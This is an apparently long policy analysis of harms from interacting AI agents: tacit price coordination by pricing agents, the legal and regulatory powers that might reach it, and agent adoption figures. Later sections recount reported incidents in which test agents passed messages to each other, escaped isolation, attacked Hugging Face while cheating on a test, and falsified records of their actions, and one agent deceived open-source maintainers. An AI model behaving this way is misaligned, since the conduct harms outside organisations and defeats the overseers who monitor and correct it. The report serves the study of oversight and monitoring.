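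How much one bad agent matters depends on how the work is organised. Four agents produced the financial report together, with each relying on the one before. If all four ran on Astra and cheated independently at the measured rate, the whole job would be honest 97% of the time (0.992⁴). Replacing one with Flash would lower that to 36%. Agents may cheat more or less often at work than in these tests, but the drop would be steep at any similar rates. In a panel of five fraud checkers, by contrast, one careless checker does little damage if any of the other four can still report the fraud.

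Variety is therefore worth seeking among checkers, but much less so along a chain of agents that depend on one another, where removing the worst model does more good. A company that picks all its own agents can vary its checkers and remove the worst model. A retailer whose agent deals with strangers' agents can't choose the models behind them and may not know what they are. The mix could also get worse over time if, as Bariach and Law fear, less scrupulous agents win more business.

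## Can existing law, supervision and standards reach these harms?

Someone needs legal authority to remove a bad agent from a market or order a change in how agents set prices. One hard case can help show who has that authority.

Suppose five retailers sell the same bottled drink on an online marketplace. Two run their pricing agents on Anthropic's models, two on OpenAI's and one on Moonshot AI's. The agents exchange no messages and see only the prices any shopper can see. At first every retailer charges $1.80. Each agent learns that cutting its price gains little, because the others match the cut within minutes, and that the others often follow an increase. Over a month the price climbs to $2.15. If the retailers still sell a total of 100,000 bottles a week, shoppers pay $35,000 more each week.

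In experiments, five sellers were much less likely than two or three to keep prices high, so this is not the most probable case. But it is a hard one for the law, because no retailer asked for the price rise and every agent served its principal. For each body of rules to reach this harm, someone would need a duty to prevent the rise, a way to detect it and the power to order a remedy.

### Why competition law needs an agreement

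Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU and UK law similarly require an agreement or a *concerted practice*, a looser arrangement in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing. A café owner who raises her prices after seeing the café next door raise its own breaks none of these laws. If matching were illegal, she would have to ignore her competitor's posted prices, and a court might have to decide what coffee should cost.

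The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns in *AI and collusion* (2026) that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate even if nobody intends it. UK law clearly bans competitors from agreeing on prices and using software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. Competitors can also break the law by passing sensitive information through a shared supplier. But when software merely follows rivals' price rises and punishes their price cuts, the ban applies only if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.

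The five retailers therefore have a duty not to agree on prices, and they have kept it.

### Cases about shared software

American courts have recently had to decide how much evidence of an agreement is enough. Two appeals courts reached different results in cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels. According to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels*, each hotel had a licence from Cendyn, but the guests who sued had given no facts suggesting that the hotels agreed on rates with each other.

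In July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a similar claim against Atlantic City casino-hotels to proceed. The guests alleged that the hotels had shared current, non-public prices and occupancy figures through Cendyn and had followed its recommendations about 90% of the time, PYMNTS reports. The judges accepted that hotels have independent business reasons to use such software. But they saw few legitimate reasons for sharing data with competitors, according to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026).

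The guests still have to prove their case. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible conflict between the two courts. Even the Third Circuit's approach would do little for the drinks shoppers, because the retailers have no common supplier and share no private data.

The government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, better shows what a court can order. ProPublica reports that the settlement requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage must also stop using competitors' sensitive non-public data to set rents, and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

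The training condition matters for the wider dispute because people who see a distinct alignment problem say that part of the remedy must be a change in how developers train agents, and here ordinary competition law has produced such a change. But RealPage had a pool of private data that a court could put off limits. The drinks agents use public prices, and a seller barred from looking at those would struggle to compete.

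### What the new state laws cover

California and New York were the first states to prohibit certain uses of pricing algorithms directly, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). Connecticut has since barred some software that sets residential rents.

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, broadly defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method, including software, that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The data can be public. A court might therefore find that the two retailers using the same Anthropic model share a common pricing algorithm. The law also covers anyone who distributes such an algorithm, including by licensing it or providing access to it, so it could in principle apply to Anthropic too.

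However, using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal only if it is part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting a recommended price. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* notes that the law does not define "coerces", but nobody in the drinks market has pressured anyone. The retailer using Moonshot AI's model might not share an algorithm with any of the others, and a legislative analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* says that businesses with proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected".

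A procedural change may help shoppers more. People who sue under California's competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by each seller, only facts that make an agreement plausible. More cases should therefore reach the stage where companies must hand over their records.

Agents may leave better records than people do. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents wrote down plans that mentioned avoiding a price war. If the drinks agents kept similar notes, a court could read why the price rose. But the notes would show that each of the five agents reached the same conclusion alone, which is a good defence under a law that requires an agreement. The retailers could therefore owe shoppers nothing, even if complete records proved that the shoppers were harmed.

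### A power that does not need an agreement

The UK's CMA can also open a *market investigation*, which examines why a whole market is working badly. It may then be able to remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. This is the clearest example of an existing power that could apply to the five retailers.

An order could limit how quickly the agents react to each other's prices. Suppose a retailer that undercuts the others earns an extra $500 an hour until they match its price. If they match it after five minutes, the retailer gains about $42, which is too little to justify a price war. If every retailer could change its price only once a day, at the same time, it could gain up to $12,000 before the others responded. Undercutting would be much more attractive, and nobody would have to change or even understand the agents. But the order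 would also delay price cuts that sellers wanted to make for other reasons.

Detection would be harder. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and lenient treatment for firms that confess. Those incentives depend on somebody knowing about a secret agreement, and the retailers' staff in the drinks market may have noticed only that profits were up. The CMA is also developing software that screens markets for suspicious patterns, which is more promising because the prices are public.

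The CMA's advice to businesses applies more directly to the agents. The CMA suggests that companies using language models for pricing test how prompt wording affects the results and explicitly tell the models not to collude. This is sensible, given how strongly wording affected prices in experiments. But the advice is not binding, and a retailer that follows it may earn less than competitors that ignore it.

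US authorities have less room to act, a difficulty that long predates AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge "unfair methods of competition" as well as agreements, but in 1984 an appeals court rejected its attempt to use this power against makers of petrol additives whose pricing practices had developed without an agreement.

### Financial supervision

Financial supervisors have no authority over bottled drinks. But suppose five bond dealers use agents to quote prices, and the agents gradually widen the gap between what they pay for a bond and what they charge for it. The mechanism is the same as with drinks, but public authorities already watch the bond market and can demand records from the dealers.

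They have also begun to consider such cases. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems might collude without their managers' knowledge, or learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, published a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance, including firms' dependence on a few suppliers. The UK's financial regulator is working with three others, including the CMA, to assess whether existing powers could apply to groups of AI agents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*.

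Financial law already requires some of the testing that agents in other markets lack. EU rules require trading venues to make their members test their algorithms, regardless of who wrote the software, and to provide an environment for doing so. This suggests that ordinary regulation can require testing of agents from different developers, at least where a venue can refuse entry to anyone who skips the test.

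But these tests are meant to prevent disorderly trading, such as a program that floods an exchange with orders. Five agents that keep their margins high without disrupting trading could pass. A trading halt would not help either, because a rise from $1.80 to $2.15 (about 19%) spread over a month would not trigger a limit designed to catch a 10% move in five minutes. Supervisors would need to look for slow changes in margins, and competition law would again matter in deciding whether anyone had done wrong.

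### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from finance. In the Act, the term means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

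This definition focuses on what a model can do, whereas systemic risk in finance is defined by the links between institutions. The difference matters in the drinks market because the harm there can arise without an advanced model. The simple learning programs that Calvano and colleagues tested also kept prices high.

Developers whose models fall into this class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. High drinks prices are not among the four risks that signatories must assess in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

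The code does mention other developers' systems, since its list of model tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk includes collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI could each test how readily their own models collude. But each would be assessing its own model, and the duty to do so does not make anyone responsible for how the three companies' models behave together.

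If a developer found a strong tendency to collude, the code would give it a reason to act, which competition law does not. Training might then reduce the tendency wherever the model was used. But a retailer that wanted high profits could switch to a model whose developer had done less to reduce it.

### Standards for identity and communication

Technical standards could help regulators find out who is behind an agent, but the most widely used ones mainly help agents connect. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which links agents to one another, make it easier to combine systems. The drinks agents never exchange messages, so better rules for messages would not affect them.

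Identity standards are more relevant to enforcement, and some already work inside closed systems. Mastercard introduced a payment service for agents in Australia in January 2026 that lets the merchant and both banks tell that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 that includes identity and security.

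The open internet mainly lacks a trusted organisation to issue identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this to the early problem of encrypting websites. Encryption became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, made it easy for almost any site to get a certificate. No single party has the standing or funding to offer a similar service for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body might do so with government money, while Mohanty wants national AI safety institutes to lead the work on identification.

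Withdrawing an identity is also difficult. If a registry bans a dishonest agent, it has no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept the agent's credentials. Credentials that expire within hours would limit the damage, but they are awkward for agents that run for months.

In the drinks market, verified identities could reveal that three of the five "competitors" belonged to the same owner. If the credentials also named each agent's model, the marketplace could see which sellers used the same one. But the credentials would not show whether $2.15 was a fair price, so someone would still have to compare prices with costs and decide what to do.

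### Which controls lie within someone's reach

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who can apply them, which makes it easier to tell whether someone has neglected a duty or nobody has that duty. The table gives some of their examples.

| Who governs the agents | What one organisation can do | What needs shared rules | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Test the whole group, log its work and restrict or stop any agent | Nothing, inside its own system | Reliable methods for testing groups; sharing of incidents found internally |
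| Several, under shared rules | Monitor its own agent and require approval for large deals | Joint tests, shared logs and monitoring of all the agents | Long-running tests open to many companies; identity systems that work across suppliers |
| Nobody governs the whole | Restrict its own agent and treat strangers as untrusted | Voluntary standards for identity and reputation | A trusted issuer of identities; monitoring and emergency halts across platforms |

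The drinks marketplace belongs in the middle row. Reid and colleagues work through a similar case, in which the marketplace bans collusion in its terms. The sellers have to monitor their agents' written reasoning, report any sign of coordination and withdraw the agents. In case they miss it, the marketplace looks for prices that rise together and suspends the agents responsible. These rules have to be compulsory, because collusion usually benefits the company that deploys the agent.

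This solves several problems that competition law leaves open. The marketplace has every seller's price, it can act within hours, and its terms can prohibit coordination that would be legal elsewhere. But it has to distinguish coordination from separate responses to a common cause. If the wholesale price of the drink rose by 35 cents, five agents might raise their prices by the same amount without coordinating.

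The marketplace may also lack a reason to look. If it takes 10% of each sale, it earns 18 cents on a bottle sold at $1.80 and 21.5 cents at $2.15, so it makes more money at the higher price unless sales fall by more than about 16%. A marketplace that competes for shoppers might still prefer low prices, but one with few competitors might need a legal duty to act.

If the five retailers sold only through their own websites, the case would move to the bottom row. No operator could suspend their agents or compel access to their logs. A competition authority could still collect the prices, and courts could reach the retailers because they are known companies. Price coordination is therefore one of the easier harms to police where nobody governs the agents.

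An attack divided among agents from three developers is harder to address. The criminal has clearly broken existing law, but the attack is difficult to detect because each developer sees only a part that looks harmless. Reid and colleagues also point out that when a failure spreads across several platforms, the operators have no forum for organising a joint response. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone's business.

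Companies are unlikely to close all these gaps voluntarily. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM. The developers were more willing to address risks that threatened the product's performance, adoption or regulatory compliance. They hesitated over safeguards that reduced the product's value or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. The study covered only one company and did not focus on agents from different developers. Still, developers would probably give low priority to preventing harms to outsiders that raise the customer's profits, unless the law gave them a reason to act.

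### Do such gaps get filled?

People who see the risk as ordinary can reply that the law always has gaps when a technology is new, and that legislators, courts and regulators fill them as cases arise. Mohanty partly agrees. He expects existing regulations to cover many of the risks from agents, but he finds no settled way to divide liability among the companies involved.

Pricing software gives this reply good support, because the legal response to it required no new theory of AI. ProPublica reported on RealPage in 2022. By the summer of 2026, the company had agreed to redesign its product, California had changed its law, and an appeals court had allowed the Atlantic City case to proceed. The UK competition authority had also opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and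 competition law*.

But these actions all concern competitors that shared a supplier, and mostly ones that shared private data. Investigators had a company to question and a flow of information to trace. The drinks case has neither, and it falls into a long-standing gap in the law that legislators know about. An official analysis by the California Legislature warned that shared pricing tools may undermine competition "even absent direct communication", yet the law still requires an agreement or coercion. Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025) reports that the bill's author also narrowed it before it passed, to avoid catching typical business practices.

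There was a reasonable case for tolerating this gap when silent coordination was rare and hard to sustain. If agents make it common, that case weakens, although the harm would still be of a familiar kind. Market investigations like the UK's offer one way to respond without banning ordinary price matching. But the history does not justify confidence that lawmakers will close the gap merely because someone has pointed it out.

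Enforcement can also be too slow. The RealPage case took more than three years to go from a news investigation to a court-approved settlement. A retailer can replace the model behind its agent far faster, so an order that names a particular product may be out of date before it takes effect. Rules about outcomes, such as a limit on how often prices may change, would last longer.

Competition law may also hinder joint testing of agents, one of the proposed remedies, because it requires competitors to cooperate and they may worry about how the authorities will see it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow down development together, and that the Trump administration criticised the request. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI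 Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official had said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

Joint testing would require much less of developers than a joint slowdown, because they could run each other's released models in a simulated market without agreeing on prices, output or release dates. The legal risk grows if they exchange unreleased models or commercial plans. An independent laboratory or a regulator could instead hold the models, run the tests and give each developer the results without revealing its competitors' secrets.

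## Will failures come slowly and small enough to learn from?

Legislators, courts and regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. That is less worrying if AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, because society can then learn from small failures before large ones become possible. But slow adoption protects people only if early failures meet three conditions:

- *visibility*: someone notices the failure and can find its cause;
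- *limited damage*: people can recover from it;
- *repair*: someone fixes the cause before the same thing happens on a larger scale.

A new medicine usually meets all three. A few dozen volunteers take it first, doctors watch them closely, and the manufacturer can change the dose or abandon the drug before millions of people take it. Starting with a few dozen volunteers would achieve very little if nobody examined them.

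### How many agents deal with other companies

The best recent figures come from online shopping, but the most prominent ones mostly measure people using chatbots. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to US retail sites on Cyber Monday 2026 was 91% higher than a year earlier. Adobe counts people who click on a link, and they may have done all the buying themselves. The same is true of the one in five shoppers who, according to Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

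According to *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, AI agents placed 197 times as many orders in Cyber Week 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. Forter counts only orders that an agent completes itself, from finding the product to paying for it. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports a similar jump in web traffic, with the security company Cheq recording 100 times as much from agents. These multiples are so large partly because the starting numbers were very small. Flagship Advisory Partners found that AI tools of every kind brought retail and travel merchants less than 1% of their traffic in the 2025 season.

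Agents still complete very few purchases. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts their share at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of the money spent. Those shares are hard to reconcile with Forter's finding that the average agent order is worth $218 and the average direct purchase $98, which would put agents' share of the money at about 0.9%. The figures may cover different merchants, but all three shares are below 1%.

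Even in these orders, two agents rarely interact. Huxiu notes that more than 80% go through web pages built for people, so the shopper's agent interacts with another agent only if the retailer uses one, for example to set prices. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) describes a closer link, in which Meta's agent Muse finds deals for Walmart's customers through a gateway that Walmart provides.

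Businesses are more cautious with agents than consumers are. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted risk their reputations, and sometimes trouble with a regulator, if an agent misbehaves in front of a customer. Their customer-facing systems often have only one agent active at a time, and it passes on the whole conversation when it hands a task to another agent. Consumers can give an agent broad powers quickly because they don't need approval from a compliance department. Companies may therefore encounter outside agents well before they planned to.

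Adoption across company boundaries is still low, but it may not stay low for long. Agents' orders on Forter's network rose 16-fold between early September and late November. At that pace, a 0.4% share would pass 6% in another three months. The pace will probably slow, because the period included the holiday sales and the launch of Muse. But Muse accounted for only about half the orders by the end, so the other agents' orders must have grown about sevenfold.

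### Fast progress and slow adoption

AI has improved faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

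AI use at work also exceeded forecasts, but by much less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

This gap makes sense because a better model removes only some of the obstacles to using it. Retailers still need to know whose agent is placing an order, and someone must still decide who pays when the agent orders the wrong thing. People also remain slow at checking agents' work. A study reported by Ars Technica, and quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up. Todd's results are therefore compatible with slow adoption and do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

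They do suggest that slow adoption leaves less time to learn from failures than it seems to. A shopping app may take years to become widely used, but its developer can give all its existing users a more capable agent overnight, and lessons from the old model may not apply to the new one. Some failures can also happen before an agent is adopted. In July 2026, agents that researchers were still testing attacked outside organisations on two occasions.

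### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, and it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, the agents left messages for one another in a shared internal service, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No person told them to do this. They were trying to cheat on the test, but the attempt did not improve their scores.

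At OpenAI's request, two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the messages to help one another cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most ran on a single unreleased OpenAI model. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

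OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not realise how significant this was. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage, which prompted OpenAI's first investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Security staff closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed before the staff understood what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and within days they attacked Hugging Face.

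OpenAI had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A general security alert finally exposed the agents on 19 July, more than a week after the attack began.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by then and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents were responsible but did not know whose model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the records that explained the attack but did not make the connection until 20 July, four days after the announcement.

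OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and required monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop when a task is impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

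### The attack on an open-source project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

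In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people in the attempt, but a maintainer refused the code. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, and that errors in some instructions made tasks seem impossible for agents to finish legitimately. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, is introducing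 live monitoring, and is checking old tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### Two readings of the incidents

In a clean case of cross-developer failure, agents from different developers would each serve their principals faithfully and still cause harm together. Neither incident fits that description. The OpenAI incident involved only one developer's agents, and one model caused almost all the trouble at AISI. Some of the agents were also individually misaligned, since they cheated, deceived people or attacked outsiders against the wishes of those running them. The incidents are better evidence about how quickly people notice and repair failures in groups of agents.

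On the hopeful reading, the incidents are examples of gradual learning. The damage was small, and the missing precautions were mostly already known. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when it added the instructions and software they run with in ChatGPT. At AISI, an ordinary code review stopped the worst attempt. Both organisations published what they had learned within weeks, and both changed their procedures. Outsiders also have a growing record to learn from. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

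One investigator of the OpenAI incident is much less hopeful. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". How the agents gave themselves away lends this fear some support. They overloaded a service and set off a general alarm, and more careful agents might have avoided both. They also falsified some records of their own actions. Greenblatt reports such falsifications in more than 7% of the transcripts examined. The ones found were easy to spot, though, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

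The hopeful reading is right about the size of the damage, but weaker on how well failures are understood and fixed. OpenAI took almost two months to understand something one of its own teams had seen in May. The July fix failed within days because it treated a sign of the problem as the whole problem. The later changes go much further, but METR and Redwood's investigation cannot show whether they will work, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the planned repairs. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data.

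OpenAI believes its agents began contacting one another without permission because it had trained them to cooperate on other tasks. If so, part of the fix has to be a change in training. But better isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary security measures, would have stopped the attack whatever the agents had learned. The incident therefore partly supports both views of the problem.

Failures involving agents from different developers would probably be harder to notice and repair. OpenAI had every agent's records and could stop them all once it understood what was happening. If the 700 attackers had come from three companies, each company would have had only part of the record, and if one had stopped its agents, the others' would have kept running. Companies already look for traces of server break-ins, but their security software would not flag many market failures, such as agents keeping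 the price of a drink at $2.15.

### Why small losses may not predict the largest one

Even if people notice and repair every early failure, they may misjudge how bad a later one could be. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the agents fail independently, about ten will fail each day. If they are identical and always fail together, then on average none will fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 will fail on the other day.

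| | Independent agents | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss on a typical day | About $10,000 | Nothing |
| Chance that a 30-day trial shows no failures | Almost zero | 74% |
| Worst day in a typical year | About $20,000 | $1 million |

A month's trial of the independent agents would produce about 300 failures, so an operator would learn the failure rate quite accurately and could predict that a day with 30 failures would almost never happen. A trial of the identical agents would most likely produce no failures. Both groups have the same average loss, but past losses are a good guide to the worst day only for the independent group.

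Growth makes this worse. The identical agents run for 100 days on average before their first failure. If their number grew during that time as fast as agents' orders did in autumn 2026, there would be about 22,000 of them by then, and the first failure would cost $22 million, with no smaller one before it to learn from.

Real groups of agents fall between these extremes. Two copies of a model in different shops see different pages and will often fail at different times. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents ran on the same model, but about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack. OpenAI describes agents that refused to take part, and a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data. But the agents also influenced one another. One that had doubts about running unauthorised code went ahead after another agent told it to.

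Shopping agents are already concentrated enough for this to matter. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in the week of Black Friday. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) uses a different measure and attributes about 70% of agents' retail activity to Muse. If 530 of the 1,000 agents in the example were identical and the other 470 failed independently, the worst day would cost about $535,000, roughly half the cost with 1,000 identical agents but more than 25 times the cost with 1,000 independent ones. The cost would be higher if the other developers' models shared some of the same weaknesses, as the evidence on correlated mistakes suggests.

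Agents in the same surroundings can go wrong together, so Anderson recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family, which is less likely to fail at the same time. He also thinks that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members started with. The evidence for this is mixed, since the goals of OpenAI's agents never went much beyond getting the answers to a test.

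One advantage of identical agents is that a developer can learn a lot from a single failure. If one copy accepts an absurd price after reading a certain message, the developer can replay the message, confirm that every copy has the flaw and correct them all with one update. A company with 1,000 human buyers would have to retrain each of them. Developers can also release an update to 1% of users first, so that a fault harms only a few people. But a gradual release won't reveal a flaw that nothing has triggered yet, such as one that depends on a message no seller has thought of sending.

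An operator can prepare for such a flaw before it appears. Bank supervisors already use *stress tests* to estimate how much a bank would lose in a crisis worse than any in its recent records. A marketplace could similarly calculate what shoppers would lose if every agent built on the most popular model failed for an hour. If the loss is too high, the marketplace can lower each agent's spending limit. A limit of $20 a day would cap the daily loss from 1,000 identical agents at $20,000 instead of $1 million. The operator would need to know which model each agent runs on, but not how likely the failure is or what might cause it.
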